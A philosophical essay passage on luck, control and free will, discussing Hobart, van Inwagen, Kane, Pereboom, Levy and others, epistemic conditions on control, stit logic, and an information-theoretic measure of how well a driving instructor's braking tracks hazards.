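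In *What, and where, luck is*, Levy replies that Lackey has put the luck in the wrong place. Levy defines luck as a lack of control combined with a modal condition, which concerns how easily things could have gone otherwise. The worker is lucky, but her luck comes before the explosion. Levy calls the explosion itself only "fortunate", meaning that it involves luck without being lucky.

People who heard about the mouse would probably still call the explosion lucky, so the distinction does not fit ordinary speech very well. It works better for control, because a person can be lucky to *have* control without succeeding by luck when she uses it. If a bump in the road hooked the driving instructor's loose brake pedal back onto its cable, he would be lucky to have a working brake. But if he then saw a child and stopped the car, the stop would be as much under his control as any other.

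A more recent proposal, *An account of luck, fortune and fate* (2026), bases luck on the difference between events that come from skill and those that don't. This would explain why winning a fair lottery is lucky in a way that winning a rigged one is not. But skill is not the same as control. Pressing a button takes hardly any skill, and a person with a working button can have all the control over a warehouse she could want.

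The demolition worker would lose her control if the luck came later. Suppose the hanger swings in a draught and touches both wires for only one second in every hundred, and she happens to press the button during that second. She cannot see the hanger, and her aim does not affect when she presses. The warehouse blows up because she wanted it to and pressed the button, but 99 times out of 100 the same press would have done nothing.

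## Chance inside the agent's own choice

The demolition worker had already decided to press the button when chance came in through a swinging coat hanger. Some philosophers, called libertarians (unrelated to the political view), think that chance can also come in earlier, while a person is making up her mind, and that people are free only because it does. They hold that people have free will and could not have it if determinism were true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Free Will* (2002) describes free will as a significant kind of control over one's actions, so libertarians have to explain how anybody could control a choice that nothing determined.

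### Hobart's argument

An old objection is that nobody could. David Hume argued in the eighteenth century that we can blame a person for an action only if it came from something lasting in her character. *Free Will as Involving Determination and Inconceivable Without It* (Hobart, 1934) turned this into an argument against libertarians, which goes roughly as follows.

1. An act is mine only if it comes from what I am, which includes my character, wishes and loyalties.
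2. An act comes from what I am only to the extent that what I am determines it.
3. To the extent that an act is undetermined, what I am does not determine it.
4. So to the extent that an act is undetermined, it is not mine.

Hobart argues that an undetermined act of will would be no more a man's own than a twitch. He compares it to an act of will that a "freakish demon" has put into the man's mind, and to legs that suddenly carry him off where he would prefer not to go. Hobart also points out that when people blame themselves by saying "How thoughtless of me!", they attribute a bad quality to themselves, and the reproach makes sense only if that quality produced the act. He thinks libertarians contradict themselves when they call a man good because of a brave choice but deny that his goodness determined it.

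The second step is the weak one, because a cause can make something likely without making it certain. In the earlier example, the driver braked for a child although there was a one-in-a-million chance that her foot would not move. Her braking was undetermined, but it came from her concern for the child as clearly as if that chance had been zero. The demon and the runaway legs seem alien because what they do doesn't depend on what the man wants, but an undetermined choice can still depend on what the agent wants.

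Some undetermined choices would be as alien as Hobart says. In his chapter of *Four Views on Free Will*, Kane (2007) imagines that John compares Hawaii and Colorado for his holiday, comes to prefer Hawaii, and then chooses Colorado by chance. Kane is a libertarian, but he agrees that this would look like a fluke and that John might want to see a neurologist.

### A thousand replays

According to Peped's *Van Inwagen's Libertarianism* (2012), Peter van Inwagen called arguments like Hobart's the *Mind* argument because the journal *Mind* published so many of them. Though he is a libertarian, he gave a new version in "Free Will Remains a Mystery" (2000). In it, Alice is deciding whether to lie or tell the truth, and nothing determines which she will do. She tells the truth. God then returns the universe to exactly its state just before her decision, lets it run forward again, and repeats this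 a thousand times.

Since her choice is undetermined, Alice will sometimes lie and sometimes tell the truth across replays. In van Inwagen's simplest case, after a hundred replays she has told the truth 53 times and lied 48 times, and after a thousand she has told the truth 493 times and lied 508 times. (The totals are 101 and 1,001, presumably because he counts the original occasion.) He thinks that watching the ratio settle would convince us that the outcome of the next replay was a matter of chance.

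But the next replay starts from exactly the same state as the original. So, as a University of Notre Dame handout explains, if it is random whether Alice lies on replay 5,087, it was random the first time too, whether or not God later carries out any replays. Her original choice therefore looks like a draw from a distribution in which each option has a probability of about one half. Van Inwagen, quoted in McCall and Lowe's *Indeterminist Free Will* (2005), asks how anyone could determine the outcome of a process that is "a matter of objective, ground-floor chance". He still believes in free will, which is why he calls it a mystery.

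In *Why Free Will Remains a Mystery*, Shabo reports Laura Ekstrom's objection that "chance" is ambiguous. It can mean that an event had a probability below 1, or that it happened without intention or purpose. Alice's choice was a matter of chance in the first sense, but further argument is needed to show that this makes it unfree. A purposeless choice would arguably be unfree, but nothing in the story suggests that Alice chose without a purpose.

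Buchak, in *Free Acts and Chance*, questions whether the ratio would settle down at all. Van Inwagen relies on the law of large numbers. If Alice has the same probability *p* of lying in each of *n* independent replays, and *L* is the number of lies, then for any margin *e* greater than zero,

P(|*L*/*n* − *p*| > *e*) → 0 as *n* → ∞.

The law applies only if a free choice has such a probability *p*, which is part of what van Inwagen is trying to prove. Perhaps Alice would lie once, then tell the truth 9 times, lie 90 times, tell the truth 900 times, and so on. The proportion of lies would then swing forever between about 1/11 and 10/11. Pruss (2022) likewise distinguishes a proportion that settles between 0 and 1 from one that never settles, and from a series in which every choice is the same.

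Buchak's point is correct, but it does little to show that Alice controls her choice. If she lied in 90 replays and then told the truth in 900, with nothing different about her beforehand, we would be at least as puzzled as if the ratio had settled at a half. The worry is that two replays can still end differently even though Alice's character, thoughts and reasons were the same up to the moment of choice.

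### An alternative the agent cannot use

Libertarians want indeterminism because it leaves more than one future open. But as Fischer points out, a different future can be possible even if the agent cannot bring it about.

A random fault in her nerves might have stopped the driver from braking for the child, but she could not have used this possibility. Suppose she had realised that the "child" was a cardboard figure and that a lorry was close behind her. She would have kept her foot off the brake because she saw a reason to, and the fault would have been no more likely to occur. An alternative adds to a person's control only if whether it happens depends on what she wants or has reason to do. An accidental alternative depends on neither, so its only effect is to stop her occasionally from doing what she means to do.

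Fischer takes the same view of the involuntary blush that would have warned Black. He argues that if a man is not responsible because he had no alternative, adding the possibility of such a blush would not make him responsible. He makes an exception for what the alternative may *indicate* about the actual events, such as a gap in the causes of the man's choice. This exception matters to libertarians, many of whom care more about the gap than the blush.

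Fischer mentions that Randolph Clarke uses a similar argument to defend indeterminism. Clarke starts with an agent in a deterministic world whose reasons cause her action in the normal way. He then supposes that the same kinds of causes leave some chance of a different result, and argues that she still has the control she had before. If he and Fischer are both right, merely adding chance to a choice doesn't give a person control, though it doesn't necessarily remove it.

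### Kane's businesswoman

Kane tries to describe an undetermined choice in which neither option would be an accident. He allows that some free acts can be determined and requires chance only in what he calls self-forming actions, the hard choices by which people make themselves who they are.

In Kane's main example, a businesswoman is on her way to an important meeting when she sees an assault in an alley. She wants to stop and call for help because she thinks it is right, but she also wants to go on because her career depends on the meeting. Kane suggests that such a conflict causes chaotic activity in the brain, which magnifies tiny quantum effects in individual neurons, so that her choice remains undetermined until she makes it.

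To explain how the choice could still be hers, Kane starts with an easier case. A man arguing with his wife swings his arm down on her favourite glass table, intending to break it. Indeterminacy in his nerves leaves it open whether he will hit the table hard enough. If it breaks, "Chance did it, not me" would be a poor excuse, because he succeeded in what he was trying to do, and chance was only an obstacle to it.

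Kane then supposes that the businesswoman is trying to make both the moral choice and the ambitious one at the same time, and that each effort creates the interference the other has to overcome. Whichever choice she makes, she succeeds in something she was trying to do, for a reason she has and now endorses. Kane says she has *plural voluntary control*, meaning that she can bring about whichever option she wills, when she wills it, on purpose and for her own reasons, without anyone forcing or manipulating her.

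The example is a good answer to Hobart. Whether the businesswoman stops or goes on, she can explain her choice, either because someone was being attacked or because she could not miss the meeting. Neither choice would be like a twitch or seem as strange to her as Colorado would to John. Fischer agrees with Kane that if responsibility required alternatives, they would have to be of this substantial kind, but he denies that responsibility requires them.

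It is harder to believe that an agent tries to make both choices at once. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incompatibilist (Nondeterministic) Theories of Free Will* notes that people often try to decide *whether* to do something, but that it is unclear what it would be to try to decide *to* do it. Trying to make two incompatible choices at once also seems irrational. Kane replies that we needn't be aware of both efforts, just as we are not aware of the brain's separate processes for handling an object and its background. He adds that it can be rational to give both options a chance when the motives for each are an important part of who we are.

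The same entry makes a more serious objection. We blame the man for breaking the table partly because we assume he freely tried to break it. To use this comparison, Kane has to explain what makes the businesswoman's two efforts free. He says they reflect a character she formed through earlier free choices, but this cannot be true of her first free choices.

### Which option wins

Even if we grant Kane both efforts, the businesswoman may seem to lack control over which succeeds. Alfred Mele and others put this in terms of luck. Suppose two worlds are exactly alike until the moment of her choice, but she stops to help in one and walks on in the other. Nothing about her beforehand explains the difference, so it seems to be just luck. Kane answers that her efforts are indeterminate, like the position of a particle, so it makes no sense to say they are exactly the same in both worlds. Mele and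 Ishtiyaque Haji reply that the problem remains even if the worlds are only as similar as they can be.

Derk Pereboom's version is called the disappearing agent objection. On theories like Kane's, only events, such as her wanting to help and her thinking about the meeting, cause the woman's choice. When her motives on each side are equally strong, these events do not determine which choice she makes. On these theories, she has no further part to play once the events have happened, so she cannot settle whether the decision occurs, as *Precis of Derk Pereboom's Free Will, Agency, and Meaning in Life* summarises the objection. According to Philosophical Disquisitions (2015), Pereboom first aimed the objection at Kane and later at Mark Balaguer, who also emphasises torn decisions.

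Kane concedes that before the businesswoman chooses, she does not control which choice she will make. He says she controls it at the moment of choice, by choosing. This is true if it means that she is the one who chooses. But as Shabo points out, the fact that someone performs an action doesn't show that it was up to her which action she performed.

Another libertarian, Christopher Franklin, argues that we can explain why a person chose one option rather than the other by citing her reasons for it, which made that choice more probable and helped to cause it. This works well when the reasons for one option are much stronger, but less well for the businesswoman, whose reasons for going on were as strong as her reasons for helping and were still there when she stopped to help.

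McCall and Lowe think that van Inwagen goes wrong by putting all the chance into a single moment. They describe Jane, who deliberates at length between Hawaii and Colorado. She is about to decide on Hawaii when she sees a spectacular photograph of the Grand Canyon. She then finds that a beach house would cost less than two weeks of trail-riding, and she chooses Hawaii after all. In a thousand replays she might choose Hawaii 452 times and Colorado 548 times, but she could justify each step every time. McCall and Lowe conclude that none of these decisions happens by chance. Their account makes Jane's choice look much more reasonable than a coin toss. Still, Jane might give the photograph more weight in one replay than in another although nothing earlier was different, so one can ask whether the weight she gives it is a matter of chance.

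Mele, who presses the luck problem, also suggests how a libertarian could accommodate it. A small boy who decides not to snatch his sister's toy deserves a little credit, even if there was a chance until the last moment that he would snatch it. By making such choices, he gradually shapes his character and the probability that he will behave well later. He could therefore become more responsible as he grows up, even though he was not fully responsible for his first choices. In *Two Libertarian Theories*, Mele (2017) argues that libertarians who explain free choices by events should prefer his "daring libertarian view" to Kane's.

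Other libertarians hold that the woman herself causes her decision, and that this is more than events in her causing it. Pereboom thinks free will would require this kind of causation, but that the evidence is against its existence. Van Inwagen thinks it wouldn't help even if it existed. In a later version of his story, a woman called Marie causes the crucial event in her brain in 30 per cent of the replays. Whether she will cause it next time looks as random as Alice's choice did.

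Another question is what Pereboom means by "settling" which decision occurs, a notion to which *On a Disappearing Agent Argument* (Mele, 2024) gives special attention. If settling a question is just making a decision about it, the businesswoman settled hers when she stopped. If it requires something more, Pereboom has to say what, without assuming that events in a person can never amount to her settling anything.

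### Undetermined but responsive

Shabo tells a story that shows what the thesis about random influence implies without using the word "chance". Clara can accept a bet by turning a key. Without her knowledge, scientists have put a device in her head that may switch on just before she decides. If it does, it scrambles the signals in her brain and makes her equally likely to turn the key or leave it alone, whatever the odds would otherwise have been. If the device stays off, she deliberates normally and, by coincidence, is again equally likely to do either. Shabo asks what makes her choice any more up to her when the device is off.

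Part of the answer is that her normal deliberation responds to reasons. Suppose she had discovered that the bet was a swindle. With the device off, she would almost certainly have left the key alone, but with it on, she would still have had a one in two chance of turning the key. So her choice can be equally undetermined in both cases, but it is haphazard only when the device is on.

Van Inwagen's replays could never reveal this difference, because they keep Clara's reasons the same every time. She would turn the key in about half of the replays whether the device was on or off. To find out whether her choice responds to reasons, we have to change the reasons, as we did for the careless braker. If A is an act that the agent's actual reasons favour, we can state the two properties separately:

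- A is undetermined if 0 < P(A, given everything exactly as it was) < 1.
- A is responsive to reasons, at least roughly, if P(A, given reasons for it) > P(A, given sufficient reasons against it).

An act can be undetermined and still be under the agent's control, and a determined act can lack that control. The driver who taps his brake in time with a song is not responding to reasons to brake, and he could do the same in a deterministic world. The driver who brakes for the child is in control although her braking is undetermined.

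The businesswoman also passes the test of responsiveness. If the people in the alley had been actors rehearsing a fight, she would have gone on to her meeting, and if the meeting had been unimportant, she would have stopped. The thesis that control requires responsiveness to aims and reasons therefore does not refute Kane's theory. But passing the test does not prove that she controls which option wins when her reasons stay the same. In that respect she is like the mother who tosses a coin for the concert ticket, since the mother's reasons affect the odds but not which daughter wins. Unlike the mother, who has no reason to prefer the daughter who wins, the businesswoman has a reason for whichever choice she makes.

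Determinism would not make the businesswoman's choice depend any more on her reasons. Suppose her motives are evenly balanced and the noise of a passing bus makes her stop. She would stop in every one of a thousand replays, but the noise is no more a reason to help the victim than a quantum event in her brain would be. A libertarian can add that she also lacked regulative control in this deterministic world, because she could not have walked on.

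## Knowing enough to act on one's reasons

Suppose a driving instructor has working pedals and wants to get Sally home safely, but the box on his lap is so tall that he can't see the road. He knows that learners sometimes miss hazards, so now and then he presses the brake in case there is one. He is no more likely to press it when a child is on the crossing than when the road is clear. From the pavement, he looks like the haphazard instructor who presses the pedals while reading his phone.

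The haphazard instructor could see the child by looking up. He has *epistemic access* to the hazards, which means that he is in a position to know the facts he needs in order to act on his reasons, but he makes no use of it. The instructor with the box would use those facts if he had them. If Sally shouted that there was a child ahead, he would brake at once. Until she does, his good intentions don't help him to brake at the right moments, so his presses influence whether the car hits anything without controlling it. (He can still control things he can feel or hear, such as roughly how fast the car is going.)

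### The road, the controls and the result

Unlike the instructor with the box, someone may know her situation but not know which of her possible actions will have the effect she wants. For example, a woman wants to open her late aunt's safe but never learned its three-digit combination. She can dial any of the 1,000 combinations, including the one that opens the safe. But if she picks a number at random, her chance of opening it is 1 in 1,000, the same as that of a toddler playing with the dial.

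Unlabelled controls put people in a similar position. *What does "Meaningful Human Control" mean?*, a training card for British defence researchers, cites the ethicist Deane Baker, who was writing about autonomous weapons. A user who doesn't know that a device has an off switch, because nobody labelled it, is not in control of the device, though a better-informed user could be. The card also mentions an unmarked dial that lets a person choose left or right but not how far. It suggests that the dial might give her "bare control", which would probably fall short of meaningful control.

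A person can also know what her situation is and how to change it without knowing whether she is succeeding. A gardener may know that her pond is low and that a tap behind the house fills it. But if she can't see the pond from the tap, she will probably turn the water off too early or too late.

Someone who doesn't know which action will work can still control the outcome if she can see the result of each attempt. If the woman at the safe can tell when the door opens, she can try the combinations in order. At five seconds each, all 1,000 take less than an hour and a half. She therefore controls whether the safe is open by this evening, though not whether it opens on her next try. But if the lock jams after three wrong combinations, her chance of ever opening it is 3 in 1,000.

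### Whether ignorance takes away control

Fischer says his theory covers the conditions of responsibility that concern freedom, "as opposed to epistemic" ones. He and Ravizza treat knowledge as a further condition. They support this with a case that Montminy (2021) retells in *Defending the Epistemic Condition on Moral Responsibility*. Kit carefully backs his car out of the garage and kills a kitten lying outside the door. It was not his fault that he didn't know about the kitten.

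1. Kit controls what he does, since his head is clear and the car goes where he steers it.
2. He is not responsible for killing the kitten, because he blamelessly didn't know that it was there.
3. So a person can have control and still not be responsible.
4. So responsibility requires knowledge as well as control.

Neil Levy argued in his 2011 book *Hard Luck* that the knowledge condition is already part of the control condition. In his example, a grandfather gives Betty peanut butter, and she has a severe allergic reaction. Nobody had told him about her allergy, and he had no reason to suspect it.

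1. The grandfather controls whether Betty has a reaction only if he can adjust what he feeds her to the facts that would cause one.
2. He can't adjust to a fact of which he is unaware.
3. He is unaware that Betty is allergic to peanuts.
4. So he doesn't control whether she has a reaction.

Alfred Mele makes a similar point about Kit, who freely presses the accelerator and moves the car backwards but doesn't freely run over the kitten. The first argument doesn't account for this difference, because it moves from Kit's control over the car to his responsibility for the kitten's death, which he may not have controlled.

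Montminy replies that the grandfather knows he is giving Betty peanut butter and does so intentionally. He therefore controls giving it to her, which is wrong given her allergy, yet he is not to blame for it. His excuse must be that he doesn't know it is wrong, or doesn't know it will harm her, rather than that he lacks control. This is a good reason to think that responsibility requires more knowledge than control does, but it doesn't affect Levy's conclusion about the allergic reaction.

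Fischer's test implies that the grandfather has guidance control of the reaction. He deliberated normally, and he would have served jam if Betty's mother had warned him, so the mechanism that moved his hands responds to reasons. If he had served jam, Betty would not have had the reaction. He passes both stages of the test, so Fischer and Ravizza need a separate condition to excuse him.

Levy's answer is better if control must respond to the agent's aims. The grandfather wanted Betty to stay well, but that wish did nothing to keep the peanut butter off her plate. If he had wanted to make her ill, he wouldn't have known to use peanut butter.

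### Reasons a person cannot recognise

The grandfather would have recognised Betty's allergy as a reason if he had known about it. Todd and Tognazzini object to Fischer and Ravizza's theory using the example of Tony, who knows the facts but can't see that one of them is a reason. Tony slaps you to amuse his friend. He can recognise everyone else's pain as a reason not to slap them, but he can't recognise your pain as a reason not to slap you.

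Tony still seems to satisfy the theory. He recognises plenty of reasons, and Fischer and Ravizza allow an agent to miss some. He can also act on the reasons he recognises, since he would sometimes refrain from slapping Jessica because it would hurt her. So he has guidance control when he slaps you, although it seems unfair to blame him for ignoring a reason he couldn't have recognised.

Fischer and Ravizza could reply that Tony's blind spot is too strange to fit an understandable pattern, so his mechanism is not responsive. But then he wouldn't be responsible for slapping Jessica either, even though he fully understands why he shouldn't.

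Todd and Tognazzini consider three repairs. One is to claim that anyone who can recognise one reason can recognise any other, just as Fischer and Ravizza claim that anyone who can act on one reason can act on any other. But people seem to have blind spots. A more modest claim is that anyone who can recognise one reason of a given type can recognise every reason of that type. If your friend admits that he shouldn't have broken a promise to Jim, it is hard to believe that he can't see what was wrong with breaking one to Jill. However, Randolph Clarke pointed out that the problem would return if Tony were blind to all reasons involving pain but recognised every other type.

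They prefer to also require that the mechanism be receptive to the *actual* reason. There must be at least one possible scenario in which the same mechanism operates, the same reason is present, and the agent recognises it. Tony fails this test when he slaps you but passes it when he slaps Jessica.

The objection damages a theory of responsibility more than it damages a theory of control. Tony moves his hand as he wants to, he knows that the slap will hurt, and he could have slapped you more gently. His moral blindness does not reduce his control over the slap, whereas the grandfather's ignorance meant that he had no control over Betty's reaction.

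The new requirement is also hard to apply when information is missing. When a child steps out, the box blocks the instructor's view. If the blocked view is part of his mechanism, he can't recognise the actual reason to brake. If it isn't, he counts as receptive to a child he can't see, because he would recognise the reason if somebody had moved the box. To find out what he controls on this drive, we have to consider only scenarios where the box stays in place.

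### A winning move that the player can't identify

Logicians who study action have a precise way of holding a person's information fixed. In *Action Types in Stit Semantics*, Horty and Pacuit (2017) use a logic whose basic notion is an agent "seeing to it that" (stit) something is the case. In one of their examples, one person places a coin on a table and another bets on which side is up.

| | The coin is heads up | The coin is tails up |
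|---|---|---|
| **She bets heads** | She wins | She loses |
| **She bets tails** | She loses | She wins |

If she can see the coin, she can make sure she wins. If it is hidden, she still knows that one of her bets will win, because each column of the table contains a win. But she doesn't know which one, because neither row contains only wins. The possible bets and their results are the same in both versions of the game, and only her information differs.

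The difference is the order of "some" and "every". Let K be the set of situations she can't tell apart from the one she is in.

- She knows *that she has* a winning move if, for every situation in K, there is some action that wins in that situation.
- She knows *which* move wins if there is some action that wins in every situation in K.

So in the second case she must be able to win by doing the same thing in all the situations she can't tell apart. To win at the hidden coin, she would have to bet heads if it is heads and tails if it is tails, but she can't tell which it is. Horty and Pacuit therefore add types of action to the logic, so that "betting heads" is the same type of action whichever way up the coin is. They also assume that she has the same types of action available in situations she can't tell apart.

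The problem had come up earlier in computer science. Herzig and Troquard (2006), in *Knowing How to Play*, describe a blind man with a light switch who doesn't know whether the light is on. He can flip the switch or leave it alone, and one of these would ensure that the light is on. An earlier logic of knowledge and strategy correctly implied that he knew one of these actions would work, but it couldn't express that he didn't know which one.

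Not knowing which situation you are in matters only if the situations call for different actions. *Together We Know How to Achieve* (2017) describes a traveller who can't tell which of two places she is in, where the road that leads to prosperity from one leads elsewhere from the other. She has no strategy that she knows will make her prosperous. On a second map she still can't tell the places apart, but she knows how to reach her goal because the same choice works in both. Similarly, the instructor with the box can prevent a collision in an empty car park by holding the brake down, whether or not a child is in front of him. He can't rely on this on a motorway, where a lorry might be close behind.

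Knowing which move wins is all or nothing on this definition, but control comes in degrees. Suppose somebody tosses the coin instead of placing it, and the person betting knows it lands heads nine times out of ten. She can bet heads if she wants to win, and win 90 per cent of the time, or bet tails if she wants to lose, and win only 10 per cent of the time. Her aim therefore makes a big difference to whether she wins, though she never knows which bet will win. If the coin is fair, she wins half the time whether she wants to win or lose.

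### Succeeding without knowing it

Davidson's essay "Intending" (1978) gives a well-known example of a man who presses hard as he writes because he wants to make ten legible carbon copies. He isn't at all confident that he is succeeding, but Davidson says that if he is, he is making the copies intentionally.

The man also seems to have some control over the copies. He presses harder for ten than he would for two, and he would write lightly if he wanted the bottom sheets to stay blank. Suppose pressing hard gives ten legible copies 60 per cent of the time. If he could check the tenth copy after the first word, he could press harder whenever it was faint and would succeed more often. So knowing how he is doing would give him more control, but he has a fair amount without it.

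Davidson's example is a problem for the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, who held that when we do something intentionally, we know that we are doing it. On one common version of her view, we also know that we are doing it intentionally. Juan Piñeros Glasscock argued against this version in 2020 by adapting an argument by Timothy Williamson that applies to anything that fades gradually. Suppose a tired driver stops on a hill, holds the car still with the foot brake, and slowly falls asleep with her foot on the pedal. At first she is holding the car still intentionally, and by the end she isn't. We can divide this time into thousandths of a second.

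1. If she is holding the car intentionally at one moment, then she knows at that moment that she is holding it intentionally.
2. If she knows this at one moment, then she is still holding the car intentionally at the next. Hardly anything changes in a thousandth of a second, so if she had stopped by then, her earlier confidence would have been too close to a mistake to count as knowledge.
3. So if she is holding the car intentionally at one moment, she is still doing so at the next.

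Repeating the third step leads to the absurd conclusion that she is holding the car intentionally while she is fast asleep. Piñeros Glasscock rejects the first step.

Bob Beddor and Carlotta Pavese answer that the driver needs to know only that she is holding the car, not that she is doing so intentionally. Carter and Shepherd explain why the original argument doesn't work against this weaker condition. If she knows that she is holding the car, it follows that she is still holding it a moment later, but her foot can do that even if she has fallen asleep. We can't infer that she is still holding it intentionally, so we can't repeat the step.

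The same argument applies to anything that a person can do only intentionally, which seems to include lying. A man might tell the same flattering lie for so many years that he gradually comes to believe it. If he can't lie unintentionally, then his knowing that he is lying at one moment would again imply that he is lying intentionally at the next. Beddor and Pavese reply that no actions are essentially intentional, which is a fairly strong claim to accept in order to keep the condition.

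They also propose that a person is in control of doing something if and only if she knows that she is doing it, and knows this because she is using her knowledge of how to do it. In their supporting example, the goddess Artemis shoots at what looks like a deer but is a papier-mâché statue. Her arrow passes through the statue and hits a real deer behind it. She doesn't know that she is shooting a deer, and she doesn't control whether she shoots one.

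Carter and Shepherd change the example so that Artemis sees ten real deer, nine of them behind invisible force fields. She happens to aim at the unprotected one and hits it. Many philosophers would deny that she knows she is shooting a deer, because she could easily have chosen one of the others, but Carter and Shepherd think her shot is under control. That judgment depends on whether we assess her control before or after she picks a deer. Once she has picked the unprotected deer, she will hit it nearly every time, but before that she has only a one in ten chance of picking a deer she can hit.

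Their examples from sport don't have this difficulty. The footballer Megan Rapinoe put 48 per cent of her shots on target, excluding penalties, and the golfer Justin Rose holed 43 per cent of his putts from 10 to 15 feet. Both were among the best in the world, so it would be odd to say they had no control over their shots. But neither could know, while taking a particular shot, that it would succeed, since they missed more often than not.

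Beddor and Pavese could require only that the player know she is taking some suitable means to success, as Davidson's man knows that he is pressing hard. Carter and Shepherd answer that the means may be uncertain too. Rapinoe might try to score by putting a certain spin on the ball and have only a 65 per cent chance of getting the spin right. They also point out that somebody who can raise her chance of success from 40 to 60 per cent by concentrating has more control when she concentrates, though 60 per cent is still too low for knowledge.

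A correct belief about how to do something can be enough for control, even if it falls short of knowledge. In an example of Yuri Cath's, Charlie follows instructions for changing a light bulb that are correct only because of a lucky printing error. According to Cath, Charlie's belief about how to change the bulb is therefore not knowledge, but he can certainly change it. The woman at the safe lacked control because she didn't know the combination, but if a misprint in her aunt's papers happened to give the right one, she could open the safe whenever she liked.

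She may not even need a belief. Carter and Shepherd imagine the baseball player Ichiro facing a pitcher who throws underarm, in a style he has never seen. He has no idea whether his usual way of batting will work, but he tries it, and it works fairly well because his eyesight and reflexes are so good. They conclude that control often explains know-how instead of the other way round. Suppose a climber believes he knows three ways up a wall, but two of them are beyond his strength. He knows how to climb the wall by only one route, because he has enough control only on that route.

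### Information without awareness

A person may not be aware of the facts that guide her movements. Carter and Shepherd mention a patient known as D.F., whom Goodale and colleagues studied in 1991. Brain damage had made her so bad at judging orientation that she sometimes called horizontal things vertical. But when the researchers asked her to post a card through slots at different angles, she did it well and began turning the card the right way as soon as she raised her hand. Philosophers disagree about whether she was really unaware of the angle. If she was unaware of it, her hand still responded to the slot as her aim required.

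Suhler and Churchland, in *Control: Conscious and Otherwise*, argue that nonconscious processes can support a robust kind of control. Levy (2007), in *Restoring Control*, argues that we control our actions only if consciousness has played a direct or indirect part in producing them. He compares two women, Eileen and Eleanor, who both oppose racism and have worked to overcome the slight automatic preference for white faces that tests reveal in them. One day Eileen is tired or distracted, and her behaviour reflects the preference. Levy cites experiments in which people doing a second task at the same time could no longer keep stereotypes out of their judgments.

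Levy infers that Eileen lacks control when she can't give the matter her conscious attention. This seems true, but it doesn't show that control always needs consciousness. Eileen needs conscious attention to stop an automatic preference that works against what she wants, whereas D.F. didn't need to interfere with her automatic adjustments because they achieved what she wanted. Levy himself allows that control may be unconscious, provided the person's own mental representations guide her behaviour.

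According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility*, Levy has also relaxed his view of what a blameworthy person must be aware of. In *Hard Luck*, he required her to be thinking, as she acted, that what she was doing was wrong. By 2014 he required her to be conscious of the facts that give her action its moral significance, but not to have them in mind at the time.

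### Finding out

Herzig and Troquard also let their blind man touch the bulb. Neither flipping the switch nor leaving it alone guarantees that the light will be on. But he can touch the bulb first, then flip the switch only if the bulb is cold. He doesn't need to know whether the light is on to follow this plan, so he has some control over the light before he finds out.

People can also get information from each other. In another of Herzig and Troquard's examples, a blind man can reach the switch, and a lame man can see the light but can't reach the switch. Neither can knowingly turn on the light alone, but they can do it together if they share what they know. If Sally's brake pedal failed, she and the instructor with the box would be in the same position. She could see the child, and he could stop the car if she told him in time.

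Ignorance is sometimes a poor excuse, because people can often find things out. Montminy describes a paramedic who can't use a defibrillator because she didn't pay attention in class. When her patient's heart stops, it is too late to learn, but she could have learned earlier. Levy accepts this kind of indirect control, which a person has over her present behaviour through earlier conscious choices, including those that shaped her habits.

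An earlier choice to blame is harder to find in a case by the philosopher George Sher. Alessandra leaves her dog in the car on a hot day while she collects her children from school. This has never caused a problem, because it is always quick. This time she gets talking to other parents and forgets about the dog, which is unconscious from the heat when she comes back. Sher holds her responsible. He says that in a sense she had control, because her own attitudes explain why she forgot, and she would have remembered the dog if she had cared more about it.

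Levy replies that explaining why Alessandra was unaware of the danger only explains why she had no control over it. In *Who's in Charge Here?*, Sher concedes that calling such actions "within our control" is awkward but defends the thought behind the phrase. Clarke, whom Montminy quotes, suggests that people in such cases may *have* control without *exercising* it.

This is true of Alessandra in one respect, since she could easily have walked back to the car if she had meant to. But she couldn't decide to remember the dog, because she would have had to be thinking of it already. She could have set an alarm on her phone when she left the car, which would have given her some control over the dog's safety even while she was thinking about something else. Whether we should blame her for not setting one depends on what she knew when she parked.

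## Measuring whether an influence tracks anything

A passenger in the back seat could learn a lot about a driving instructor by recording every junction, each time he brakes, and every collision. She would have to measure three things separately: how much the outcome depends on what he does (influence), how much what he does depends on the road (tracking), and how well the resulting pattern serves his aim. An instructor can do well on any two of these and badly on the third.

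### A hundred junctions

Suppose a learner drives through 100 junctions, 10 of which have a hazard. She doesn't notice any of the hazards, so the car will hit something at each of those 10 junctions unless the instructor brakes. At the other 90, the car hits nothing whether or not the instructor brakes. She repeats this drive with four different instructors.

| Instructor | Hazards at which he brakes | Clear junctions at which he brakes | Tracking (bits) | Collisions |
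|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attentive | 9 of 10 | 1 of 90 | 0.34 | 1 |
| Haphazard | 1 of 10 (expected) | 9 of 90 (expected) | 0 | 9 (expected) |
| Perverse | 0 of 10 | 90 of 90 | 0.47 | 10 |
| Always brakes | 10 of 10 | 90 of 90 | 0 | 0 |

All four have the same influence, because at a hazard the chance of a collision is 0 if the instructor brakes and 1 if he doesn't.

The figures for tracking come from information theory, which measures uncertainty in bits. An event with probability *p* carries log₂(1/*p*) bits of surprise. Heads on a fair coin carries 1 bit, a hazard at one of these junctions carries 3.32 bits, and a clear junction carries only 0.15. *Entropy* is the average surprise. If X is the state of a junction, its entropy is

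H(X) = 0.1 × 3.32 + 0.9 × 0.15 ≈ 0.47 bits.

*Mutual information*, written I(X;C), is the average amount by which learning the instructor's act C reduces this uncertainty. When the attentive instructor brakes, the chance of a hazard is 9 in 10, which leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty. When he doesn't brake, the chance is 1 in 90, which leaves 0.09 bits. He brakes at 10 junctions and not at the other 90, so the average left over is 0.13 bits, and

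I(X;C) ≈ 0.47 − 0.13 = 0.34 bits.

The haphazard instructor draws ten junctions by lot and brakes at those. The chance of a hazard is 1 in 10 whether he brakes or not, so his method of braking carries zero bits of information about hazards. He can expect to prevent one collision, but in about a third of such drives he would prevent none. The information measured in a single drive can be above zero by chance. If the lot happened to pick three hazards, the passenger would calculate about 0.03 bits from her notes, and she would need to watch more drives to find out that this was luck.

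The perverse instructor's acts carry complete information about the hazards, more than the attentive instructor's do, yet the car hits something at every hazard. Mutual information measures how closely acts correlate with situations, regardless of which act goes with which situation. A second instructor could detect every hazard by braking whenever the perverse instructor doesn't. The perverse instructor is in control if he wants collisions, since he gets all ten, but not if he wants a safe journey and has learned the warning signs the wrong way round. In that case he is like Pettit's father, whose son always did the opposite of what he advised.

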